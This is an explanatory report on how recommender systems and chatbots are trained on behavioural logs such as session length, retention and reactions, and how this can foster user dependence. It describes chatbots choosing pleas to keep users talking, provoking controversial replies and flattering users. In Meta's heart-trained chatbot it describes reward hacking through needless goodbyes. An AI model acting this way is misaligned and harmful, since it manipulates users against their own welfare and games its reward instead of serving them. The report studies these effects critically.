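# Learning rewards from behavioural logs: how training on session length and retention can produce dependence

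## What does it mean to learn a reward from behavioural logs?

A recommender system is software that picks what each user sees next, such as a video, song, post or product. A chatbot replies to a user's messages, and a companion chatbot does so in the role of a friend, partner or character. Companies improve both partly by studying behavioural logs, which are stored records of users' messages, views, session times, returns and departures. Engineers mark some of the logged events as successes and others as failures, then adjust the system to produce more of the successes. Learning a reward from behavioural logs means using these marks in place of a judgement about whether the system did well.

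Engagement is the usual word for what the log measures, and it covers any logged measure of use, such as clicks, watch time, messages and return visits. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) defines it more carefully, as behaviour in the normal course of use that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Engagement is therefore a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what is actually wanted, and how well it matches that is an open question in each case.

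### From one conversation to a trained chatbot

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, and its staff have published their method in unusual detail. Suppose a user opens the app, sends a character six messages, gets six replies and leaves. The log then contains six pairs of message and reply. This visit is a session. Session length is the time spent or the number of messages sent between opening the product and leaving it, so this session is six messages long.

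*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) infers whether a reply was good from what the user did next, without asking them. A reply gets the value 1 if the user sent at least *K* more messages after it, and 0 otherwise, where *K* is a chosen number. With *K* = 2, the first four replies in our conversation get a 1 and the last two get a 0. These values are labels, which mark whether each logged example counts as a success for the learner. The idea is that a dull reply makes people leave soon after they read it. Users also leave for unrelated reasons, such as dinner being ready, but these should roughly average out over millions of conversations. Systematic reasons for staying do not average out, so a reply that keeps people by making it awkward to leave will tend to get a 1, as will replies they enjoyed.

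The next step is supervised learning. Engineers give a model many examples with the right answer attached, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions come close to those answers, ideally on new examples too. Irvine and colleagues drew on 50 million partial conversations and trained versions of GPT-2, a small and by now old language model, to estimate

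$$R(r_i) = P(y_i = 1 \mid r_i,\ \text{the conversation so far}),$$

where $r_i$ is the chatbot's *i*-th reply and $y_i$ its label. The trained GPT-2 is a reward model: a model that predicts a label, and whose predictions then score another system's outputs. The log covers only replies that users actually received. A reward model gives a score to any reply at all, including one that the chatbot has only just drafted.

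Chai used its reward model this way. The chatbot, a larger model called GPT-J, drafts four replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. A system's policy is the rule by which it chooses what to show or say in a given situation, and this selection step changes the policy without changing GPT-J itself. Chai then compared groups of at least 10,000 new users, with and without a reward model, for thirty days. In the best version, a reply got a positive label only if the conversation continued and the user did not press the button for a different reply. This version raised the share of users active on day thirty by about 30% relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

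That share is one form of retention, which is the share of users who come back on or by a given later day. Firms choose different days. Irvine and colleagues mostly care about day thirty, *Sports Agent* (2026), on a conversational system for sports data, counts people who return exactly seven days after their first active date, and makers of short-video apps commonly mean the next day. Return time is the gap between the end of one session and the start of the next. Churn is users leaving a product and not returning. The log doesn't show whether an absent user has left for good, so someone has to decide how long an absence must last before it counts as churn.

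The training that lengthens sessions most may not raise retention most. When Chai's reward model predicted only whether the conversation would continue, conversation length rose by 23.6% and day-thirty retention by 12.1%. When it predicted only whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another, conversation length rose by 3.6% and retention by 24.7%. A company that says it optimises "engagement" therefore tells us little unless it specifies which measure it means.

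### Label, reward, launch criterion

In the Chai example, behaviour supplied the labels for a predictor. It can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where there is no right answer to copy. A policy acts and receives a number called the reward. An optimisation procedure then shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward, including reward that arrived much later. For example, whether someone opens an app tomorrow depends on everything they saw today, so their return can't be credited to any single video.

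*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, that uses behaviour in both ways. Eight scoring models, trained with past behaviour as the label, predict how a user will respond to each candidate video, such as how long they will watch and whether they will like it, comment or follow. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then decides how much weight each prediction gets when the app ranks its videos. The policy's main training signal is return time, which it learns to make as short as possible over many sessions, but it also gets some credit for immediate watching and interaction.

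Behaviour can enter in a third way, when a company uses it to decide which version of a product to launch. In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns live users to two versions. *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (2018), a tutorial, explains that usually one group gets the current version and the other gets the new one, and the company compares them on a chosen measure such as sessions per user. Random assignment lets the company attribute a difference between the groups to the new version. *Sports Agent* reports a comparison without randomisation. Seven-day retention under the new version was 2.39 times the old figure, but one measurement came from July and the other from October, at different stages of the sporting competition, and the paper acknowledges that the upgrade alone cannot explain the gap.

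Randomising an experiment does not make the chosen measure a good one. Kohavi (2012) reports that a bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave users very poor results, yet the two measures Bing used to track its progress both improved. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, presumably because people had to search again and clicked more advertisements.

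Launch decisions can act as a form of training even when no learning algorithm is involved, because a company that keeps trying variants and keeps the ones that raise a metric is slowly optimising that metric. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict, among other things, whether a user would reply within ten minutes. They found these models too easy for the chatbot to exploit as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, so they used them only to help rank candidate replies when assembling training data. The main reward came from the preferences of paid annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. New versions also went through seven-day A/B tests on "breadth" (the share of days on which a person used the product, averaged over people) and "depth"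 (how much use there was among those who used it at all). Seven of the eight versions deployed after launch raised both. A company could therefore truthfully say that it keeps users' behaviour out of the reinforcement-learning reward, and still ship a chatbot that repeated selection had fitted to that behaviour.

### Why firms like logs

Instead of relying on logs, a company can pay annotators to judge a system's outputs or ask the users, but both are slower and more expensive. Irvine and colleagues point out that the standard method needs contractors to rank tens of thousands of responses for each system, and that contractors find it hard to say what would engage somebody else. Nie and colleagues, who had more money to spend, preferred annotators because a company can control the quality and mix of annotated data, while signals from live users stay noisy even after heavy filtering.

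Explicit ratings have the advantage of letting users judge their own experience, but they are sparse and skewed. Chai asks for a star rating on only 5% of responses, and 84.3% of the ratings it receives are the maximum of four stars. At Meta, users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, so a model trained on these ratings came to favour flattery. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 for the same fault. Surveys can ask better questions, such as Facebook's question about whether a post was worth people's time, but a company can survey only a small fraction of its users, and not often.

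Logs, by contrast, accumulate automatically as people use a product. Stray and colleagues put the difference in quantity at many orders of magnitude, and more data improves performance. At Chai, each tenfold increase in training examples, up to 24 million, added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. An ordinary annotation budget would not cover that many examples.

Logs also record behaviour that is closely tied to revenue. Irvine and colleagues call retention the overall metric that commercial operators will often try to optimise, and Cai and colleagues describe the number of daily active users as the core value of a short-video app. The link to revenue is looser than critics sometimes assume. Stray and colleagues note that in many settings better-targeted content does not translate directly into income, and that a subscription service needs people to stay subscribed,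 regardless of what they do on a given evening. Still, a manager who can see retention change within days will find it hard to prefer a measure of welfare that takes a year to arrive and may never do so.

### From clicks to watch time to retention

Recommender targets have changed over the past fifteen years, each time in response to a fault in the previous target. In early 2011 YouTube's recommendation team put views above everything else and set its algorithm to maximise clicks, which measure the appeal of a title and thumbnail. Business Insider recounts that view counts shot up, which felt like success until the team saw that people were clicking on videos and then abandoning them.

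From 2012 YouTube rebuilt its service around watch time, the time users spend viewing, to reduce what a spokeswoman quoted by Fortune (2019) called deceptive clickbait. *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a blog post for video makers, explained that the system would favour videos that added to the viewing time of the whole session, including whatever the viewer watched afterwards. The post treats more viewing as a sign that people are happier with what they have found, and adds that it creates more opportunities for revenue. Watch time was an improvement because it is harder to fake than a click, but the post does not test its assumption that people who watch longer are happier. By 2019, according to Fortune, YouTube was looking for a measure of "quality watch time" but had not decided how it would work. YouTube later listed survey responses among its signals, alongside clicks, watch time, sharing,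 likes and dislikes.

Researchers also began training systems on whether people come back. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) trained a system for browsing depth and return time, and by 2023 Kuaishou was using return time as a reward in its live app. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a system on a platform with hundreds of millions of users. Because it is hard to tell what prompted someone to return, the system treats saving and revisiting as substitutes for retention, and promotes items that it predicts people will save and look at again. Retention looks like the most respectable of the three targets, on the reasoning that people may be misled by a thumbnail once but are unlikely to keep coming back for a month to something that does them no good.

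### The same log from two different people

That last inference is the weak point, because a satisfied user and a dependent user can leave the same log. Two people, Anna and Ben, might each open a companion app at eleven every night, exchange sixty messages and return the next day. Anna enjoys it and would choose it again on reflection. Ben has resolved several times to stop, and is short of sleep. Their records match, so any rule of the kind described above gives them the same labels. A reward model trained on those labels scores the replies that kept Ben up as highly as the ones that pleased Anna, and an A/B test counts both users as retained. A product change that turns occasional users into people like Ben raises all of these numbers. This can happen without the system or the company aiming to make anyone dependent.

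Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that a platform that cares only about its users' happiness can still serve them badly if it treats what they do as what they want. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

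Some long conversations in real logs are worrying, so length is an unreliable measure of success. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chats from people caught up in delusional exchanges with chatbots. After a message expressing romantic interest, the remaining conversation ran more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also continued for longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or its sentience. This is a correlation in an unusual group of people, and a user who is already absorbed may well both express romantic interest and stay longer. But a label based on continuation counts such messages as successes whichever way the causation runs.

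Describing the difference between Anna and Ben requires terms for things the log doesn't record. Welfare is how well a person's life goes for them, which may differ from what they choose in the moment. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little consensus on a more exact definition, but Ben's case hardly depends on one. Compulsive use is use that a person repeatedly tries and fails to limit, or continues against their own considered wishes. Dependence is a lasting state in which a person finds it hard to do without a product and is harmed in some way because of it. Psychologists have questionnaires of varying quality for measuring dependence. Heavy use alone doesn't meet either definition, so somebody who talks to a chatbot for six hours a day at work may be neither a compulsive user nor dependent. A student who can no longer write an email without a chatbot, and whose own writing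 has suffered, may be dependent without ever having tried to stop.

The student is probably closer to the typical case than the lonely user of a companion app. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, those who counted as dependent agreed most strongly that chatbots made their lives easier, and only five of them mentioned companionship. They also reported using chatbots several times a day, while the other participants reported using them several times a week. Frequency of use is therefore some evidence of dependence, but a programmer who keeps a chatbot open all day without being dependent on it would log more use than most of the dependent group.

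## How do recommender systems learn to bring people back?

A recommender that learns from retention learns to make people open the app more often. This is harder than learning to attract clicks, which come within seconds and can each be traced to one item. A return visit comes hours or days later, and the user may have watched a hundred videos by then, so it is hard to tell which of them brought the user back.

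Cai and colleagues, who built the return-time system at Kuaishou, compare a return visit to a win at Go, because neither shows which earlier choices led to it. Returns are also noisy, because they depend on events outside the app and differ between weekdays and weekends. Very active users come back soon whatever they see. The system also keeps changing its policy for choosing videos while it waits for users to return, so a return may reflect a policy it no longer uses.

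Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which earlier actions deserve credit for a later outcome. Reinforcement learning usually handles it by discounting, which multiplies a reward by a number γ, slightly below 1, for every step between the action and the reward. With γ = 0.95, a reward a hundred steps away shrinks to about 0.6% of its size. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) object in *Beyond Temporal Proximity* that discounting favours recent actions over distant ones, whether or not the recent ones mattered more.

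### Kuaishou's method, step by step

The Kuaishou method, introduced in 2023, is called RLUR, for "reinforcement learning for user retention". It treats a person's use of the app as a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing a task as a series of steps. At each step the system observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The description assumes that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next.

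Suppose a user opens Kuaishou at noon. The app requests a batch of six videos, and each such request is one step. The state covers her age, gender and location, what she did with the videos from her last three requests, and the videos on offer. The action is a set of eight numbers between 0 and 4, one for each of the eight scoring models. Those models predict watch time, a short view, a long view, a like, a follow, a forward, a comment and a visit to the creator's page. Each candidate video *j* then gets the score

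$$f(a, x_j) = \sum_{k=1}^{8} a_k\, x_{jk},$$

where $x_{jk}$ is the *k*-th model's prediction for that video and $a_k$ is the weight that the policy has given to that model. The user sees the six videos with the highest scores. So the policy never picks a video directly. It can only decide that, for this user at this moment, a likely comment should count for more than a likely long view. That leaves it eight numbers to learn, which is far easier than learning to choose among all the videos on the platform.

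She keeps scrolling, the steps repeat, and at 12:20 she leaves. If she opens the app again at 18:20, her return time is six hours. The last request of the session receives that figure and every earlier request receives zero. The policy's objective is to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-1}\, T(s_i),$$

where $T(s_i)$ is the return time after session *i*. Cai and colleagues set γ to 0.95, so the tenth return counts for about 63% as much as the first. The sum includes every hour between sessions, the night among them, and it has no target. Six hours is better than eight, and two is better than six.

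RLUR trains a second model, called a critic, to pass the six hours back to the earlier requests. The critic estimates the total discounted return time that will follow from a given state and set of weights. Training makes its estimate at each request agree with its estimate at the next one, so the return time after a session gradually affects the estimates for the session's earliest requests. Cai and colleagues discount only between sessions, because discounting within a session would give the first videos of a long visit almost no credit for what happened after it.

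One return time per session is still very little to learn from, so RLUR adds helper rewards at every request for seconds of watch time and the number of likes, follows, comments and shares. The justification is that these correlate with sooner returns. RLUR also adds a small bonus for reaching kinds of user history that the system has rarely seen, to encourage exploration. A separate critic predicts these quantities, and the policy learns to lower predicted return time and raise predicted helper rewards, weighting the two equally. A change that lengthened sessions without changing return times would therefore count as an improvement.

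The remaining parts of RLUR deal with noise and with differences between people. Another model predicts how soon each user will return, and the reward becomes the actual return time divided by the predicted one, capped at 3, where lower is better. RLUR takes a threshold that 60% of return times fall below, say 20 hours, and estimates the chance that the user will return sooner than that. If the chance is 75%, the predicted return time is 25% of 20 hours, or five hours. (This is a lower bound on the average, which is easy to compute.) Returning after ten hours then scores 2, and returning after four scores 0.8. The division keeps the policy from being rewarded for users who would have come back quickly anyway. It also means that the policy can still improve its score on a user who is predicted to return within the hour, by bringing them back within half an hour.

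RLUR also trains one policy for highly active users and another for less active users, because a single policy would learn mostly from the highly active ones. To keep training stable, it gives less weight to old examples that no longer resemble what the current policy does.

### Small percentages of very many people

Cai and colleagues first tried RLUR in a simulator built from Kuaishou's logs. Average return time fell from 2.036 days to 1.892, and next-day retention rose from 58.7% to 61.8%. They then compared it with the cross-entropy method on live users. This simpler procedure tries many settings of the ranking weights, keeps the best and samples new settings near them. The live gains were far smaller. They grew for about a hundred days, then levelled off at 0.450% for how often people opened the app, 0.2% for daily active users, 0.053% for next-day retention and 0.063% for seven-day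 retention.

App openings rose more than twice as much as daily active users, so at least part of the gain came from people opening the app more often on days when they already used it.

The paper calls these results quite significant, on the grounds that differences of 0.01% in retention and 0.1% in daily active users are statistically significant on short-video platforms. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large, and with enough users even a tiny difference can meet that test. *Coarse-to-fine Dynamic Uplift Modeling for Real-time Video Recommendation* (2024), also from Kuaishou, applies the 0.01% standard to the company's estimates of daily active users, citing the hundreds of millions of people who use the app each day. Such differences also matter commercially. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation*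 (2026) equates a gain of 0.162% in a similar measure with roughly one million more users a day.

Cai and colleagues report only average gains, so we can't tell from their test how any one person's use changed. If everybody's use rose by 0.45%, somebody who opens the app ten times a day would open it once more every three weeks, which could hardly hurt anyone. But the average would rise by the same amount if about one user in 220 opened the app twice as often and nobody else changed.

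### Pinterest's substitutes for retention

A company can reward something that predicts retention but happens sooner and more often. This is called a surrogate reward. RLUR uses surrogates as helper rewards, while recommenders at Pinterest, where people save images called Pins to their own boards, rely mainly on them.

*Impatient Bandits* (2023) gives the condition under which a surrogate can soundly replace the long-term outcome. Once we know the surrogate's value, also knowing which recommendation the user saw must not improve our prediction of that outcome. If saves are the surrogate, two recommendations that produce the same number of saves must also produce the same number of returns. Pins that people save and forget would break this condition.

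Pinterest's November 2025 method, described in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, gives a save a positive label only if the user sees the Pin again on her own profile the same day, or taps it there that day or in the next six days. The ranking model learns to predict this label alongside clicks and ordinary saves. In the final ranking score, the new prediction carries 1.27 times the weight of an ordinary save. Each revisit is credited only to the save of the same Pin, so assigning credit is a matter of matching records.

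The paper supports the label with a correlation. People who revisited a saved Pin sooner were active on more days in the following month, though the paper concedes that active people may simply revisit sooner. The better evidence is a live test from April to June 2025 with about 12 million users in each group. The number of active users rose by 0.08%, their total activity by 0.10%, and total time spent by 0.39%. Sessions of five minutes or more rose by 0.41% per user, but the number of people with any such session did not measurably change, so roughly the same number of people were having more long sessions.

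The label also changed what people saved. Saves rose most for topics such as beauty, architecture and entertainment, which people like to look at again, and tended to fall for finance, health and quotations. People often save Pins on health, parenting and crafts but revisit them less. Someone who follows health advice and doesn't need to look it up again has presumably been well served, yet her save counts for less than one she keeps returning to.

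By July 2026 Pinterest had a more general method. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) first searched for behaviour that comes before lasting increases in use. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. A statistical model predicted this change moderately well from roughly a thousand candidate features of a single day's behaviour. Given one person who made the change and one who didn't, it ranked the person who did higher 65 to 70% of the time.

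In the raw counts, glancing at many topics was a good sign that a person would return, but it became a bad sign once Wang and colleagues adjusted for how many Pins the person had seen and for their recent habits. Saving Pins and following a chain of related Pins remained good signs after the adjustment. The median user also came back about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions of more than five minutes than after shorter ones. Wang and colleagues note that this finding is observational, and keen users would both stay longer and return sooner even if session length had no effect.

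This search produced three rewards. Each is based on what a recommendation leads to, and none requires reinforcement learning. In the results below, a "successful session" is one with at least one action such as a search, a save or a tap to enlarge a Pin.

| Reward on the home feed | What it responds to | Successful sessions | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | Saves, downloads and screenshots later in the same session, with less credit for later ones | +0.36% | +0.10% |
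| New interests | Engagement with a Pin unlike the user's established interests | +0.1% | +0.15% |
| Shallow views (negative) | Enlarging a Pin and leaving it almost at once, with no useful action afterwards | +0.16% | +0.35% |

The deeper-session reward also raised weekly active users by 0.1%. Pinterest has since added this reward to the models that rank search results, related Pins and notifications. In the notifications test, weekly active users rose by 0.11%.

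Wang and colleagues first applied the negative reward to any view shorter than one second that led to no further action. The home feed's overall figures improved, but over a longer period retention and engagement worsened among less active users. For these users, a view of more than half a second was already a sign of interest, so the penalty was removing Pins they liked. With a half-second threshold for less active users and one second for the rest, the trend in active users turned positive for both groups, and people reported Pins or asked to hide them less often.

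This penalty applies to Pins that fail to hold people's attention. It doesn't limit use, and a version for related Pins increased sessions longer than five minutes by 0.70%.

### Other ways to assign credit

Recommender systems can also use a rule from psychology to decide which items deserve credit. The peak–end rule holds that people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. *Can Psychological Heuristics Enable Long-Term Optimization* reports a large field experiment on Facebook Reels in which the system used this rule to identify the most memorable moments of a session and trained its retention model on them. Daily active users and sessions both rose. Using public figures, the paper estimates that the gain is worth about $555 million a year in revenue.

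Corcoll and colleagues use a language model to identify which videos helped bring a user back. The model is given the user's video history and told that she later returned, and it names up to five videos that plausibly contributed. Those videos share the reward in proportion to the importance the model assigns them. The evidence so far comes from logs and simulations, and the model's explanation of why a user came back could well be wrong even if it is plausible.

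In one of their simulations, the system learned to keep the user for longer without showing her better videos. The simulated user leaves when the videos become repetitive, and the language model's explanations yielded a rule for avoiding this. When the rule took the whole history into account, total reward per session rose from 3.8 to 13.2. The increase came from longer sessions, which grew from about eight videos to thirty, the most that the simulator allowed. The average reward per video fell slightly, from 0.467 to 0.442.

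### What the retention papers leave unmeasured

Cai and colleagues write that retention "reflects user satisfaction" but do not test this. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* had already argued in 2019 that satisfied people will use a system more often, so the time between visits can indicate satisfaction. But the time between visits is just as short for Ben, who opens his companion app every night although he has resolved to stop.

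Staff at Kuaishou have since been more cautious about behavioural signals. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) call clicks and watch time indirect proxies and ask people directly, "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appears on about 0.5% of views and fewer than 2% of people respond, so there is less than one answer for every ten thousand views. In *Mend the Measurement Gap*, Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) at YouTube Shorts also warn that the same watch time can come from enjoyment, passive consumption or inattention, and they include survey-style feedback among their training signals.

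According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), several platforms reported that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention. Other surveys showed no such link, and the paper identifies no clear public evidence of one. Whether or not the link holds, someone can be satisfied with each video and still wish the next morning that she had watched fewer.

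The experiments on RLUR and Pinterest's two methods did not measure whether users were glad they had returned, or whether they had tried to cut down, slept less or given up something they valued more. The closest measures of complaint in the Pinterest results are hides and reports, which concern particular Pins. None of the three methods capped a measured harm while maximising retention, as constrained reinforcement learning could.

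## How do chatbots learn to keep people talking?

A chatbot writes its own replies, whereas a video app chooses among videos that other people have made. Training on behavioural logs can therefore change a chatbot's tone, the questions it asks and how it reacts when someone wants to leave. A chatbot company also gets feedback sooner and more often than Kuaishou, which gets one return time per session, because it can see after every reply whether the user answered.

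Chai Research's 2023 experiments compare the effects of different labels on live users. The exact figures deserve some caution because the models are long out of date and the preprint is an unfinished draft, with "X%" in place of some results.

### What Chai's labels rewarded

Chai labelled a reply a success if the user sent at least *K* more messages and a failure otherwise, so *K* determines how many replies at the end of a conversation count as failures. In the earlier conversation of six messages and six replies, *K* = 2 marked the last two replies as failures. *K* = 1 would mark only the last one, and *K* = 4 the last four. *K* = 8 would mark all six, because none was followed by eight more messages. Irvine and colleagues tried all four values. Conversations were longer with *K* = 2 than with *K* = 1, but higher values didn't lengthen them further.

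Suppose a user writes that she is going to bed, and the chatbot drafts four replies. The reward model estimates the chance of at least two more messages at 0.30 for a plain goodnight, 0.45 for a joke, 0.60 for a question about tomorrow and 0.70 for a plea to stay a little longer, so she sees the plea. Selecting the highest-scoring draft can make a rare kind of reply common, even though the chatbot drafts it no more often than before. If one draft in ten is a plea and the reward model always scores pleas highest, users would see one 10% of the time with a single draft, 34% with four and 81% with sixteen.

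These numbers are invented, but Chai did find that more drafts meant longer conversations. Going from four drafts to eight lengthened them by 6.9%, and going from four to sixteen by 13.6%. Chai stayed with four because extra drafts cost more to produce and can slow the reply. Adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%, and a two-second delay by 6%. A continuation label therefore also depends on how fast the service is, so a good reply that arrives late is more likely to count as a failure.

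More training data made the reward model much better at lengthening conversations. With 24 million examples, it lengthened them by about 50%, although roughly 14 percentage points of that came from letting it read more of each conversation. Making the model ten times larger added 5 points, less than half of what ten times more data added. Because data helped more than model size, apps that already have many users have an advantage. Longer conversations also produce more labelled replies for training the next reward model. Irvine and colleagues hoped to create a loop by alternately retraining the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations.

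Chai also recorded retries, or requests for a different reply, in its thirty-day test of three labels. The table gives the changes relative to a chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retry rate | Day-thirty retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

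The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the test can't reliably separate "both" from "does not retry". "Continues" is well behind, although it lengthened conversations most, and it is not obvious why. Retries fell by about the same amount under all three labels, so a drop in bad replies doesn't explain much of the difference. Perhaps a retry is a clearer signal because the user is judging a reply they have just read, whereas people stop talking for many reasons.

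The gains in retention also grew during the month. They rose by about the same number of points each time the elapsed time doubled, so a one-week test would have understated them.

Irvine and colleagues also tried labels based on users' star ratings. A reward model that predicted the top rating of four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, plus or minus 2.5 points, so it may have had no effect. Models that predicted at least two or at least three stars lengthened them by 9 to 10%. Avoiding replies that people disliked seems to have mattered more for conversation length than finding the ones they rated highest.

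### Provoking an answer

Chai measured how long people talked and whether they returned, but did not report what the selected replies were like. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), researchers at Meta and New York University, studied this in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. They labelled 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot, Meta's public research chatbot, in several ways, using data from August 2022 to January 2023. One label was 1 if the user answered at all, which is Chai's rule with *K* = 1. Others required an answer of at least twenty words, or an answer of at least five words that sounded positive or joyful.

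Pang and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict each label and used it to choose the best of twenty drafts. Crowdworkers then compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, looking for replies that were sensible, engaging and friendly. GPT-3.5, a language model, checked each reply for particular faults and agreed with the researchers' judgements more than 90% of the time. The net preference in the table is the percentage of comparisons that the new reply won minus the percentage it lost.

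| Label used for selection | Net preference | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 32.5% | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replied | −1.0 | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User wrote 20 words or more | +12.0 | 46.0% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Positive reply, 5 words or more | +6.5 | 41.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joyful reply, 5 words or more | +9.5 | 49.0% | 8.5% | 6.0% |

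Selecting for any reply produced the most controversial messages. Pang and colleagues suggest that these may provoke people into answering once more. Under this label, an angry correction counts the same as a friendly answer.

Each percentage is based on only 200 replies. The number of controversial replies rose from 34 to 49 under the "replied" label and fell to 17 under the "joyful" label. The number of unfriendly replies rose from 18 to 25, which could easily be chance. Pang and colleagues did not test the new versions on live users, so we know what sort of reply each label selects but not whether people would have talked for longer.

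The crowdworkers most liked the replies selected to draw long answers from users, although more of these replies were unfriendly than ordinary BlenderBot's. A good overall preference score can therefore hide a fault in a minority of replies. Replies selected for joy avoided this fault and were still preferred to the ordinary ones. Pang and colleagues caution that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also steer people away from talking about injustice or a bad day. And if Ben sounds cheerful during the late-night chats he has resolved to stop, a label based on joy will count them as successes.

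Pang and colleagues also wanted to train on how many more messages or words the user would send in the conversation. Their classifiers predicted these labels correctly less than 60% of the time, against 50% by chance, so the team dropped the labels. The classifier that predicted whether the user would send one more reply reached 68%. Any one chatbot reply presumably has little influence on how a conversation goes ten messages later, which may be why Chai gained nothing from raising *K* above 2. This weak influence also pushes engineers towards training on immediate reactions, which a chatbot can get by being annoying.

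### Training for hearts, and getting goodbyes

Meta has also trained a chatbot on reactions that users give deliberately. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this work on Meta AI, the company's general assistant. Users can attach a heart, called a Love Reaction, to a reply, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. Users who gave hearts to ten percentage points more of the replies they received on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The correlation was somewhat weaker for a thumbs-up. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the assistant on their first day, but people who are inclined to like chatbots may well both give hearts and come back. Han and colleagues warn that retention itself can be much harder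 to model, so they use hearts as a proxy for it, as Pinterest does with revisited Pins.

The reward model learned from a million replies, 100,000 of which had hearts. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. The chatbot then generated four replies, and training adjusted it towards the one the reward model scored highest. This made the preference for hearts part of the chatbot, whereas Chai's selection step left the chatbot unchanged.

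Han and colleagues compared a baseline that ignored hearts with a "moderate" version that gave them a weight of 0.1 and an "aggressive" version that gave them 0.3. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a reward for helpfulness and 0.3 to one for safety, both learned from the judgements of trained annotators.

In a live test with at least a million user prompts per version, the moderate version received 9.7% more hearts and the aggressive one 28% more. Hearts are rare, so the 28% gain amounts to about 280 more per million replies. That gain was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but its replies did not get longer.

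The average helpfulness score dropped by 4% under the moderate version and by 16% under the aggressive one. The rate of safety violations on test prompts rose from 11.4% to just under 13% in both. Han and colleagues summarise the results as an increase in hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". This somewhat overstates how well the moderate version did, and it is hard to reconcile with the aggressive version's results.

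The aggressive version also began to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, with phrases such as "bye, sending love!" This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward by exploiting a flaw in how engineers defined or measured it, without doing what they wanted. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The reward model learned this pattern, and the chatbot then learned to say goodbye more often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% in the moderate version and 2.8% in the aggressive one.

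One user greeted the chatbot, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The chatbot learned to close conversations from a signal chosen partly for its link with retention. A continuation label would have penalised the same farewells. The habit came from where in a conversation people happen to leave hearts, not from any decision at Meta that conversations should be shorter. Han and colleagues do not report whether retention changed in the live test, but they suspect that this sort of hacking sacrifices long-term engagement for short-term approval. They limited it by lowering the weight on hearts, and suggest that future work could instead reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is already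 high.

### Choosing between versions is also training

Han and colleagues also recommend using their reward model, along with other checks, to decide which versions of the chatbot to release. Their reason is that, across ten earlier versions, the model's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts among live users. A reward model can therefore affect which chatbot the public gets even when it isn't used for training.

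A company does much the same when it chooses versions by A/B test. Let $v_t$ be the current version, $v'$ a proposed change and $M$ the measured retention. The rule is

$$v_{t+1} = \begin{cases} v' & \text{if } M(v') > M(v_t), \\ v_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This is hill climbing, one of the simplest optimisation methods. It involves trying a change, keeping it if it improves the result, and repeating. It also resembles reinforcement learning in which a whole update to the model receives a reward of 1 or 0.

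This kind of testing is weak optimisation in terms of the information it provides. Each accept-or-reject decision provides at most one bit, so fifty tests provide at most fifty bits, while Chai's reward model learned from as many as 24 million labelled replies. Testing is also limited to changes that somebody has thought to propose. But those changes are far from random, since the engineers who propose them usually know which measure will determine whether they are launched. Tests also cover the whole product, including features that no reward model scores, such as the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation or the speed of its replies.

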